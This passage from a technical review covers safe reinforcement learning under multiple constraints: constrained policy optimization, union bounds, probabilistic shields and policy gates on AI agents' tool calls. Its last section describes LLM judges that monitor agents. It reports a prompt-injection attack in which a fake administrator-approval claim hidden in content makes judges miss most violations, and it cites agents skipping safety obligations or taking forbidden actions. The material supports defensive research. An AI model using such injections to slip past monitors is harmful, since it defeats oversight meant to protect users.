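The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, so the policies it tries along the way can exceed any of the limits. A second theorem covers policies represented by a two-layer neural network, under further assumptions about the data and the cost functions. Its bound includes an additional error term that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that term requires a network about 256 times as wide.

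Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a jointed arm, each with two cost limits. The costs fell below their limits much faster than with a Lagrangian method. Two limits are too few to show how the algorithm performs with many, and Lim and Yoo argue that handling one cost at a time slows learning as the number of costs grows.

### Dropping redundant and conflicting gradients

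*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares cost gradients by the cosine of the angle between them. Two constraints are redundant if the cosine is above one threshold and conflicting if it is below another. At each update, the method goes through the gradients in random order and keeps a gradient only if it is neither redundant nor conflicting with those already kept. It then picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it by the fraction of gradients kept.

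The cosine between the delivery robot's two cost gradients is −0.51. If the conflict threshold is −0.5, the gradients conflict, so the method keeps whichever comes first and takes half a step to reduce that cost. This update can still raise the other cost.

The convergence theorem assumes that some policy meets all the limits, that the gradients change smoothly, and that none is longer than a constant *G*. It bounds the average squared length of the gradient that the method uses by three terms: one that shrinks as training continues, one that depends on the step size, and *G*² times the average number of gradients dropped per update. But the assumptions already limit each gradient's squared length to *G*², so, leaving aside the Lagrangian weights, the bound adds nothing once the method drops an average of one gradient per update. A short gradient also doesn't mean that the costs are within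 their limits, because training can get stuck at a policy that exceeds them.

The evidence from experiments is better. Simulated robots had to follow a circle without leaving a boundary, driving too fast or driving too slowly. The table gives the reward and the highest of the three costs as a multiple of its limit, both averaged over four learning algorithms.

| Robot | Gradient shaping: cost | Reward | All gradients added: cost | Reward | Most exceeded limit only: cost | Reward |
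|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.77 | 293 | 1.68 | 164 | 1.81 | 99 |
| Car | 0.72 | 197 | 2.94 | 22 | 2.73 | 5 |
| Drone | 1.01 | 551 | 1.75 | 312 | 1.70 | 314 |

Without the minimum speed, the limits conflict less, and adding all the gradients gave slightly lower costs than gradient shaping for the ball and the drone, but also lower rewards. Both sets of tasks together covered 24 combinations of robot, limits and learning algorithm. The average cost still exceeded a limit in 11 of them with gradient shaping, usually by a small amount, and in 17 with all the gradients added.

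Yao and colleagues also tested a method that they label CRPO. In the tasks with three limits, its worst cost averaged roughly one and a half to three times the limit. This result is weak evidence about Xu and colleagues' algorithm, because the tested version is Lagrangian and picks at random from all the costs, including those already within their limits.

### Limits at every reachable state

A policy can meet a cost limit on average and still be dangerous in situations it rarely encounters. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) therefore requires the expected future cost to be at most ε from every combination of state and action that the policy can reach. This is stricter than limiting the average over whole runs, but it still limits only an expected cost.

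An exact Lagrangian solution would need a separate weight for each cost at each state and action. Zhou and colleagues replace these weights with a formula. If *Q*ᵢ is the predicted future cost *i*, their method multiplies the reward's part of the update by

exp(−κ(*Q*₁ + … + *Q*ₙ)),

where κ is a constant. If the predicted costs are 0.1 and 0.3 and κ is 3, the reward counts for only 30% of its usual weight. The weight on each cost grows with the prediction for that cost.

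They argue that this formula plays the same role as the exact weights, but they don't prove that training converges or that the policy will meet the limits. The final update doesn't include the limit ε, so the method has no way to keep adjusting itself until the policy meets that limit.

The experiments combined objective suppression with Recovery RL, which hands control to a second learned policy when the predicted risk is too high. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. With Recovery RL alone, a high weight on avoiding collapse made the second policy ignore obstacles, while a low weight led the robot to collapse in front of them.

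| Task and method | Reward | Collisions | Other violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 (collapse) |
| Walking, with suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 (collapse) |
| Walking, with suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 (collapse) |
| Driving, Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 (out of lane) |
| Driving, with suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13.0 (out of lane) |

Suppression reduced collisions in both tasks. In the walking task, the setting with the fewest collisions also had the most collapses, though this difference is within the variation between runs. Reward in the driving task fell by a third, though Zhou and colleagues call this loss small.

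### Solving for all the limits together

LOCU, Lim and Yoo's method, solves the optimization problem from constrained policy optimization for all the limits at once. It first uses Löwdin orthogonalization, a technique from quantum chemistry, to rewrite the gradients in coordinates where the trust region is a ball. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the gradients are listed.

The new coordinates make the calculation more reliable when gradients are nearly parallel, but they describe the same problem, so any conflict between costs remains. LOCU also shrinks the problem by leaving out limits that no update in the trust region could reach. It groups nearly parallel gradients when it builds the coordinates, but still enforces each of their limits. It ignores a cost whose gradient is almost zero, even if that cost is over its limit.

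When some costs exceed their limits, LOCU computes the shortest weighted average of their gradients, which gives the delivery robot the step (0, −1). It also requires costs already within their limits to stay there under the linear approximation. Lim and Yoo prove that the direction opposite to the shortest average lowers every exceeded cost unless the gradients cancel out. Gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel out, so LOCU leaves the policy unchanged.

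The proof covers this direction only before LOCU adjusts it to protect the other costs, so the theorem does not rule out an adjusted step that raises one of the costs it is meant to lower. Suppose a third cost is exactly at its limit and has the gradient (1, −2). The step (0, −1) would raise it by 2, so LOCU takes the step (−0.89, −0.45) instead. This lowers the time spent going too fast by 4.02 but raises the time spent going too slow by 0.45. No small update could have lowered both while keeping the third cost within its limit.

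Lim and Yoo also assume that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Because of the linear approximation, a cost can still exceed its limit by up to *L*δ after an update, where *L* bounds how sharply the cost's gradient changes. They do not prove that training converges to a good policy.

They tested LOCU with 2 to 18 limits, using five random seeds:

- **Circle tasks, 2 to 9 limits.** LOCU kept all the average costs within their limits, including when several limits were near-copies of one another.
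- **Two walking robots, 3 limits each.** LOCU and an older method, SDAC, both met all the limits and earned the highest rewards.
- **A two-legged robot crossing a field of hazards, 6 limits.** The limits covered balance, height, foot timing, speed, hazards and energy. The costs for balance and height were roughly 30 times their limits. SDAC put most of its weight on costs that it could barely change, while LOCU did much better.
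- **The same task with 18 limits.** Lim and Yoo added two looser copies of each limit. LOCU earned about the same reward and met all the limits by the end of training, when it had to enforce an average of only 4.9 per update.

When Lim and Yoo gave the six-limit problem in its original coordinates to a modern solver, it reported only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate, but the policies still had similar trouble. Frequent solver failures therefore do not explain the poor results in this task. The same solver did much better in LOCU's coordinates. LOCU's extra computation is modest. With nine limits, training took 25 minutes, compared with 23 for a version of CRPO.

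### What a runtime shield still has to do

Setting a limit on expected cost to zero would in theory produce a hard constraint, because a cost that is never negative has an expected total of zero only if the probability of incurring it is zero. But Lim and Yoo's theory requires a policy strictly below the limit, and no policy can have an expected cost below zero. CRPO's bound also allows a small excess after any finite number of updates.

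A shield is therefore still necessary for events that must never happen. It is needed during training as well as after, because a policy may start out exceeding several limits at once, as in LOCU's walking tasks. A learned recovery policy can't replace the shield, because the walking robot still hit obstacles when it used one. These methods also don't check that a permitted action exists in every state. A warehouse robot could meet all its average limits and still occasionally enter the aisle where its radio and battery limits conflict, so the shield has to keep it out.

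Limits on expected cost are better suited to quantities whose total matters, such as energy use or wear. Engineers should measure these costs with the shield running, because its corrections can change them. For example, a shield that brakes to prevent collisions might push the delivery robot over its limit on time spent driving too slowly.

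## Bounding the probability that any constraint fails

In some systems, no policy can rule out every violation. A gust of wind can push a drone into a building however carefully it flies, so a shield that required zero risk would have an empty winning region. Engineers can instead limit the probability that a run breaks any hard constraint. With several constraints, that probability depends on how often they fail together, which engineers rarely know.

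### The union bound

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that constraint *i* fails at some point during a run, and let *N* be the number of constraints that fail in that run. *N* is at least 1 whenever anything fails and 0 otherwise, so the probability of any failure is at most the average of *N*. That average is the sum of the *p*ᵢ, which gives

P(at least one constraint fails) ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ.

By the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, the probability that any constraint fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. That sum equals the expected number of failures, whether or not the failures are related, and the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the expected number. An expected-cost limit of 0.1, with a cost of 1 for each constraint that fails, therefore keeps the probability of any failure at or below 10%.

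If ten constraints each fail with probability at most 1%, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%. The table shows possible values of this chance when each constraint fails with probability exactly 1%.

| How the failures are related | At least one fails | At least two fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.43% | 10⁻²⁰ |
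| In five fixed pairs, one pair at a time | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is 0.1 per run in every row. Dividing it by the average number of constraints that fail in a run with any failure gives the probability that a run has any failure. When all ten constraints fail together, the union bound of 0.1 is therefore ten times too high.

### When probabilities can be multiplied

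Multiplying the constraints' failure probabilities gives the chance that they all fail in the same run only if the failures are independent. Two monitors that share a camera, for example, may not fail independently. If two constraints each have a 1% chance of failing, the product is 0.01%, but the true chance that both fail can be anything from 0 to 1%.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how strongly such failures can depend on each other. In 18,000 missions, one AI agent handed work to another, and a program checked whether each agent had kept to its rules. When both agents were instances of the same language model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened this dependence, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

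If two constraints with failure rates of 1% were as closely linked, both would fail in about 0.95% of runs, 95 times the rate given by multiplying the two. At least one would fail in about 1.05% of runs, so the union bound of 2% would be about twice the actual rate.

The survival probabilities of individual steps can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, provided each probability is conditional on earlier outcomes. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of a first failure at the next step is at most 0.1%. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is then at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the run can fail with probability up to about 63% even though each step looks safe.

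### Dividing a risk budget

Engineers can also use the union bound in reverse, starting with a limit on the probability of any failure, called a risk budget, and dividing it among the constraints. They can then check each constraint separately against its share. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes the simplest rule, which gives every constraint an equal share. The budget also has to cover every step, so with ten constraints, 1,000 steps and a budget of 1%, an equal share is one in a million for each constraint at each step.

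Unequal shares can be better. Suppose the warehouse robot's position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the wall limit and the radio limit share a budget of 1%. With 0.5% each, the robot must stay 0.26 metres inside both limits. If it works beside the wall but well within radio range, it can give 0.99% to the wall and 0.01% to the radio. It then needs a margin of 0.23 metres at the wall and 0.37 metres at the edge of radio range, where the larger margin doesn't restrict its work. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares while the controller runs.

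Assuming that failures are independent would barely loosen the limit on each constraint. To keep the chance of any failure among ten constraints within 10%, the union bound allows each constraint a 1% chance of failing, and independence allows 1.05%. If the constraints always failed together, each could have the full 10%, so equal shares would leave nine tenths of the allowed risk unused. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) compares the two rules for operations that may overrun together because they share staff and equipment. It notes that the individual bounds alone cannot justify a looser rule than the union bound, because the failures might never coincide.

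Getting a tighter bound than the sum of the individual risks requires information about how constraints fail together. One way is to simulate many runs and count those in which at least one constraint fails, instead of counting each constraint's failures separately. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) describes summing the individual risks as easy but conservative, and derives a much tighter bound by assessing them jointly.

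Bhardwaj and colleagues do something similar for chains of agents in which every stage has to succeed. With four stages that each succeed 75% of the time, the failure probabilities add up to 100%, so the union bound guarantees only a success rate of at least zero. Their method measures how stages fail together and computes the lowest success rate consistent with the measurements. On data from a four-stage chain, measuring fourteen statistics instead of ten raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%. They warn against fitting a standard dependence model instead, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

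### δ-shields judge each action separately

A probabilistic shield permits some risk. The simplest kind, the δ-shield, compares the lowest failure probability the agent can achieve from its current state with the lowest it can achieve after the proposed action. It permits the action if δ times the second probability is no more than the first. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the minimum failure probability.

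In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues show that a δ-shield does not limit the total risk. In one example, an agent passes three points in a row. At each of the first two, it can take a detour with no risk or a shortcut that ends in failure 10% of the time. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. At each of the first two points, the minimum risk from there on is therefore 10%, and taking the shortcut raises it to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits both shortcuts, because half of 19% is less than 10%. An agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds a limit of 20%. With 20 shortcuts before the unavoidable risk, the shield would still permit every one, and the total risk would be 89%.

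The same shield can also allow too much risk in a single step. If the limit is 10% and the safest action carries exactly that risk, the shield permits an action with a risk of 14%. The shield is too strict when the safest action carries no risk, because any positive δ then rules out every action with even a tiny risk.

Other shields share this weakness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes probabilistic logic shields, which multiply the policy's probability for each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescale the results to sum to 1. If the policy chooses equally between two actions, one 99% safe and the other 50% safe, the shielded policy still picks the less safe one about a third of the time. These shields normally look only one action ahead.

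In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) test a shield that looks further ahead. It permits an action if some continuation keeps the chance of a violation over the next *h* steps within 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those close to the safest available. The shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. In one task, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a deferred risk. The final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes both without a shield and with *h* at 75 or below, but never failed with *h* = 100.

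### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Giving the shield a memory of the risks taken so far would prevent the second shortcut in the example with three points. But Heck and colleagues prove that when some risk is permitted, no shield can guarantee both correctness (here, keeping every policy within the risk limit) and minimum interference, even with memory. Shields can guarantee both when the permitted risk is zero.

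Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room offers a safe action and an action that is certain to fail, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. The agent's policy can be any of these:

| Action in room 1 | Action in room 2 | Probability of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | yes |
| Fails | Safe | 0.5 | yes |
| Safe | Fails | 0.5 | yes |
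| Fails | Fails | 1 | no |

The shield's decision can depend on the history of the run and on the action the agent now proposes, but not on what the agent would have done in the other room. Suppose the agent is in room 1 and proposes the failing action. There are two cases:

1. The shield blocks it. It then also changes the policy in the second row, which was safe, so the shield is not fully permissive.
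2. The shield permits it. To prevent the policy in the last row from failing with certainty, it must then block the failing action in room 2. This changes the policy in the third row, which was also safe.

Either way, the shield loses one of the guarantees. The argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 10%, for example, the agent could fail at the start with probability 5%, reach the coin toss with probability 10%, and otherwise finish safely. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk after reaching the coin toss is at most 50%.

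No run in this example contains two violations, because the agent enters only one room. The conflict is between choices on different branches, so a shield cannot detect it by monitoring a single run, even with unlimited memory.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues therefore give up part of one guarantee or the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it did not take. For each step so far, it adds up

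(probability of reaching this step) × (minimum risk after the choice − minimum risk before it).

The shield permits a choice as long as the total added risk stays within an allowance, which is the limit minus the lowest risk achievable at the start. In the example with three points and a limit of 20%, the allowance is 10 percentage points. The first shortcut uses 9, and the second would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks the second because the total would be 17.1.

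This shield never changes a safe policy, but it can also permit an unsafe one. In the coin example, the failing action in either room uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the whole allowance, so the shield permits it in both. With ten equally likely rooms and a limit of 10%, the shield would permit the failing action in all ten, and an agent that took it in every room would be certain to fail.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It measures how much the agent's choices have reduced the risk relative to the most dangerous policy, and permits a risky choice only once the reduction is large enough. With three points, the most dangerous policy has a risk of 27.1%, so the agent must reduce the risk by 7.1 percentage points to meet the limit of 20%. Taking the first detour reduces it by 8.1 percentage points, after which the shield permits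 the second shortcut. The shield blocks the first shortcut because the agent has not yet reduced the risk. Every shielded policy is safe, but in the coin example the shield blocks the failing action in both rooms when it could safely have permitted it in one.

A shield is saturated if it is safe and permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. In the coin example, one saturated shield permits the failing action only in room 1, and another permits it only in room 2. A third lets the agent choose it with probability up to one half in each room. All of them divide the risk budget between the rooms in advance. This wastes none of the budget, because the agent can enter only one room and the union bound is exact for events that cannot both happen.

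Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. To get close to one, they start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of past choices. They add each choice if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits stays within the limit. The order matters because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a later one.

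The log can also grow while the agent is running. The shield then blocks a new risky choice the first time it comes up and may permit it from the next episode. The shield must not update during an episode, because it could then permit the failing action in room 1 whenever an episode reaches room 1, and the one in room 2 whenever an episode reaches room 2, which would reproduce the unsafe policy.

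### How the shields compare in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a power management system, with up to 87,000 states. On each they ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent and one that acted at random, using three different limits on the probability of failure. The table gives some of the results. In each pair, the first number is the probability of failure and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. Bold figures exceed the limit.

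| Task and agent | Limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Built while running | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | **12.5%** | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 5% | **47.9%** | 0%, 77% | **47.9%**, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 20% | **24.0%** | 0%, 21% | **24.0%**, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
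| Small drone task, random | 5% | **96.2%** | 0%, 72% | **5.2%**, 84% | 0%, 72% | 0%, 72% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 20% | **91.2%** | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The additive δ-shield, which compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio, exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved like either no shield or the strictest one. The shields built from logs stayed within the limit every time and usually permitted more than the other safe shields. They helped little with the random agent on the drone tasks, probably because that agent rarely repeats a history that the shield has already approved. The pessimistic shield permitted no more than the strictest one in practice, and the optimistic shield was no better than the additive δ-shield.

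The extra computation was manageable. The shield built at runtime handled at least 700 decisions per second, compared with at least 2,200 for the strictest shield, and none of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. All of them require engineers to know the exact transition probabilities.

### One limit for all constraints, or one limit each

The theory of Heck and colleagues covers one set of bad states and one limit on the probability of ever reaching it. Engineers with several constraints can merge the bad states into a single set, as shields computed from games do, and the theorems apply unchanged. Merging is also less conservative than using the union bound, because a run in which several constraints fail counts only once. Suppose a drone crashes in 4% of runs and loses its radio signal in those same runs. It meets a joint limit of 5% but would fail separate limits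 of 2.5% for each constraint.

A single limit on the probability that any constraint fails cannot be stricter for some constraints than for others. If crashes may occur in 0.1% of runs and signal loss in 5%, a joint limit of 5.1% would allow crashes in up to 5.1% of runs. A joint limit of 0.1% would enforce both requirements, but it would also hold signal loss to 0.1%, far below the 5% allowed.

Separate limits bring back the problem of joint feasibility. Suppose an agent must choose between L, which breaks constraint A, and R, which breaks constraint B, and each constraint may fail with probability at most 0.4. The agent can meet either limit alone. But if it chooses L with probability *x*, meeting both requires *x* ≤ 0.4 and 1 − *x* ≤ 0.4, which is impossible. With limits of 0.5, the agent must choose each action with probability 0.5, so no deterministic policy works. Checking the minimum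 risk for each constraint separately would miss both the conflict at 0.4 and the need to randomize at 0.5.

This affects more than the starting state. The shields of Heck and colleagues fall back on the safest actions, and with separate limits there may be no action that is safest for every constraint. For each state, a shield would have to calculate every combination of risks that some single policy can achieve. The impossibility proof still applies, because a single limit is a special case of separate limits.

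Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2* (2026), solve this problem for a known model. They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier shielding method strictly guaranteed several separate limits. Each state carries one counter per requirement, which records the probability with which the agent must still meet that requirement. The agent chooses how likely it is to take each action and assigns new counters to every possible next state. For every requirement, the average of the new counters must be at least the current counter, and a single policy must be able to achieve all the counters assigned to a state. *SC2* proves that the agent never runs out of permitted choices, stays safe during training, and can still reach the best reward available to any safe policy.

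Their specifications can also contain one probability inside another. In the tests, the agent had to stay, with probability at least 50% or 90%, in states from which it had at least a 60% chance of avoiding danger forever. The method worked on four simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. But each task had only one kind of unsafe state, so the tests don't show how well the method works with several separate limits. Each requirement adds a dimension to the set of achievable counters, which is likely to make the set much harder to compute.

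### Declaring a budget in advance

This use of counters also gets round the impossibility result, because it gives the shield information about the branches the agent doesn't take. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for a single limit. At each step, the agent declares how much risk it will allow itself in every possible next state. The shield accepts the declaration if the average of these risks, weighted by each state's probability, is within the current budget.

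In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, which averages 0.5 and permits the failing action only in room 1. It can also declare the reverse, but it cannot declare 1 for both, because the average would be 1. Every safe policy therefore has a declaration that permits it, and no declaration permits the unsafe one. The impossibility proof does not cover this shield, because it defines a shield as making decisions based only on the history and the proposed action, and this shield also uses the declared budgets. Learning is harder with this shield, since the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions.

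### Shields learned from data

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also drop the assumption that the transition probabilities are known. They sample each action repeatedly in a simulator and calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals.

The intervals must all be correct at once, so the method applies the union bound again. For 95% overall confidence with 5,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.001%. Dividing the error probability this way is much less restrictive than dividing a risk budget among constraints. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 samples, a single interval at 95% confidence puts its probability below 0.37%. With the error probability reduced to 0.001%, the bound is 1.2%, only about three times as high.

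Neither figure is zero, so engineers can't rule out a transition from data alone. They have to know which transitions can occur, or assume a minimum probability for those that do. The overall guarantee also depends on both the permitted risk and the confidence in the model. If the permitted risk is 1% and the confidence is 95%, the chance of a failure in the first run can be as high as 6%, because the model may be wrong.

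In tests on three simulated tasks, each in two versions, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields based on the most likely probabilities often missed it with small and medium samples, although their rewards were high. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes with each of three random seeds, too few to detect a small excess over the limit.

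When no simulator is available, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the intervals from a fixed dataset and blocks actions whose worst-case risk is too high. Brorholt and colleagues adapt this method to an agent that gathers data as it learns, so the shield starts strict and loosens over time. In one task, where a strong pull drags the agent towards an obstacle, the final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with one.

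A strict early shield can also stop the agent from gathering the data that would loosen it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, which removes any guarantee during training. The final policies can exceed the threshold too. In an aircraft task with a 5% threshold, about 8% of episodes ended in a violation with the shield and 7.3% without it. On most steps, the shield found no sufficiently safe action and fell back on the least unsafe ones.

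## Gates on the tool calls of AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, and a gate can check each proposed call against the operator's written policies before the tool runs. A blocked call has no outside effect, so the gate can use blocking as the fallback for any combination of violations, as long as doing nothing wouldn't also break a policy. This makes simultaneous violations much easier to handle for a gate than for a robot's safety layer.

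### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray uses the example of an office assistant with three policies. It must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient, transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user revokes its access.

The ideal gate prevents every violation and never interferes with an agent that complies. Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the policy meets two conditions:

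1. It is a safety property, so every violation happens at a definite moment.
2. The gate can work out, from the calls already carried out, whether the next call would make compliance impossible. For the transfer limit, this takes one running total per recipient per day.

The theorem assumes that there is some way to comply and that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data.

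If both conditions hold, the gate blocks any call that would make compliance impossible. If the policy is not a safety property, some endless run violates it even though the agent could still have complied at every point. A gate that never interferes with compliant agents must allow every call in that run, so it cannot prevent the violation.

Merging any number of safety policies gives another safety policy. A run that breaks the merged policy breaks at least one of the originals at a specific moment. Nothing the agent does later can undo that violation, so the merged policy is also broken from that moment.

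The merged policy can also rule out calls that every original policy allows. Suppose one policy requires the next call after a cancellation to be the refund, and another forbids refunds without a manager's earlier approval. If the assistant cancels a booking before it has approval, the first policy blocks everything except the refund, and the second blocks the refund. The assistant has broken neither policy, but it cannot make any call, including a request for approval. Intersecting separate shields leads to the same kind of dead end. A gate built for the merged policy would refuse the cancellation until the manager had approved the refund.

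Ray also asks whether engineers can check in advance if a set of rules will ever block anything. An algorithm can decide this for spending caps, quotas, revocations and similar rules, as long as their counters only go up and no rule compares its counter with another's. The algorithm needs to consider only one recipient, even if the assistant pays thousands, because each recipient's total changes independently. If the rules can use two counters that also go down, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

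### One refusal for several violations

If an AI assistant tries to email a customer's tax number to an unapproved address after the user has revoked its access, the call breaks two policies. The gate can prevent both violations by refusing the call. The same is true however many policies a call breaks, so the gate doesn't need to rank them.

However, a gate can keep an agent safe by refusing its calls and still leave it unable to finish anything. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate. One retail policy told the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. NOMOS's compiler finds such rules and exempts the tools they depend on. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the compiler's checks, 8 of the 14 airline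 rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules it produced could not function.

The compiler checks each rule for deadlock separately, which is itself a single-violation assumption. Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass this check and still block each other. For example, the tool that verifies a customer's identity may require an open case, while the tool that opens a case requires a verified identity.

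A joint check could find such loops. It would start with the tools the agent can use at first, add every tool whose conditions those tools can satisfy, and repeat until there were no more to add. The agent could never use any tool left out. This works if a condition stays satisfied once the agent has met it, which is not true of a confirmation that covers only one call.

### Duties, deadlines and rewrites

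Blocking is not a safe fallback when a policy requires the agent to act. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. The gate has to allow the payment because the agent may confirm it later. If the agent never does, the rule is broken and the gate cannot take the money back. Refusing all payments would prevent the violation but also block agents that comply.

Software that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but a gate in front of an irreversible tool cannot. Engineers can sometimes remove the problem by replacing the two tools with one that completes both steps or neither.

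A deadline is violated at a definite moment, but a gate cannot prevent the violation by refusing an action, because the deadline passes even if the agent does nothing. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, simulate an agent that arranges medical evacuations. One of their rules allows a flight for an urgent casualty to launch only within an hour of the casualty report. The gate can refuse a launch after 61 minutes, which leaves the casualty waiting even longer, but it cannot make the agent launch within the hour. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express a duty such as getting the casualty to a surgical facility.

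*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) found unfulfilled safety obligations in 56.9% of runs by the language model GLM-5.3, and forbidden actions in 30.0%. It also tested whether other models could spot the missing actions, using 120 cases with an average of 2.8 missed obligations each and 120 cases with none. The best model found 49.0% of the missed obligations and identified exactly the right set in 9.2% of cases. The models did worse when more obligations were outstanding at once.

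Some gates rewrite a call instead of refusing it. As with other corrected actions, a rewrite that satisfies one constraint can violate another. Suppose an assistant tries to send a medical file to a patient's doctor, who is not on the list of approved recipients. The gate changes the address to the company's support inbox, which is on the list. But another policy allows only clinical staff to receive medical files, so the rewritten call breaks a policy that the original satisfied.

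Ray's theorem allows a gate to rewrite a call only if the new call keeps compliance with the whole policy possible. The gate therefore has to check the new call against every policy and block it if any check fails. Rewriting does not let a gate enforce any additional policies, but it can reduce the loss from mistakes. If a gate wrongly stops 10% of compliant calls, and rewriting them instead loses at most a quarter of each call's value, the average loss falls from 10% to at most 2.5%.

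### When judges make mistakes

A program can add up payments exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgment. Gates often use a language model, called a judge, for such questions. The judge's miss rate is the share of violations it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of compliant calls it flags.

Suppose each policy has its own judge, and a call goes ahead only if every judge approves. A call that breaks policies A and B passes only if both judges miss it, so the rate at which such calls pass cannot exceed either judge's miss rate. If the miss rates are 10% and 20%, at most 10% of these calls pass, however closely the judges' errors are related. Multiplying the rates to get 2% is correct only if the misses are independent.

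False alarms add up instead. The table assumes that each judge has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| How the judges' errors are related | Call that breaks both policies passes | Gate refuses a compliant call |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as often as possible | 10% | 5% |
| Independent | 2% | 9.75% |
| They coincide as rarely as possible | 0% | 10% |

With ten judges and a false alarm rate of 2% each, the gate refuses between 2% and 20% of compliant calls, or 18.3% if the errors are independent. The extra judges give little protection against a call that breaks only policy B, because they check for violations of other policies.

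By this argument, a call that breaks several policies is no harder to catch than one that breaks a single policy, provided the miss rates are measured on calls that break the same combination of policies. Suppose the judge for policy A misses 10 of 100 violations, and those 10 are the only ones that also break policy B. Its overall miss rate is 10%, but it misses every double violation, so the gate depends entirely on the judge for B to catch those calls.

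An attacker can also make judges fail together. Ray tested judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide text in emails and files to take control of an agent. Adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 28.6% to 77.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. If the two judges' errors were independent before the attack, 6.5% of the violations would have got past both. After the attack, at least 57.1% must get past both, because the two miss rates add up to 157.1%.

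Engineers can lower the miss rate by making a judge flag more calls, but the judge may then block many compliant ones. When Ray set a target miss rate of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant requests. With a target of 5%, all 23 judges tested had to block everything because there were too few example violations to justify a looser setting. To keep the risk over a 20-step task within 10%, Ray's method requires at least 199 example violations before the gate can allow anything. Using complete tasks as the examples avoids dividing the risk among the steps, but these tasks must resemble the ones the agent will face.

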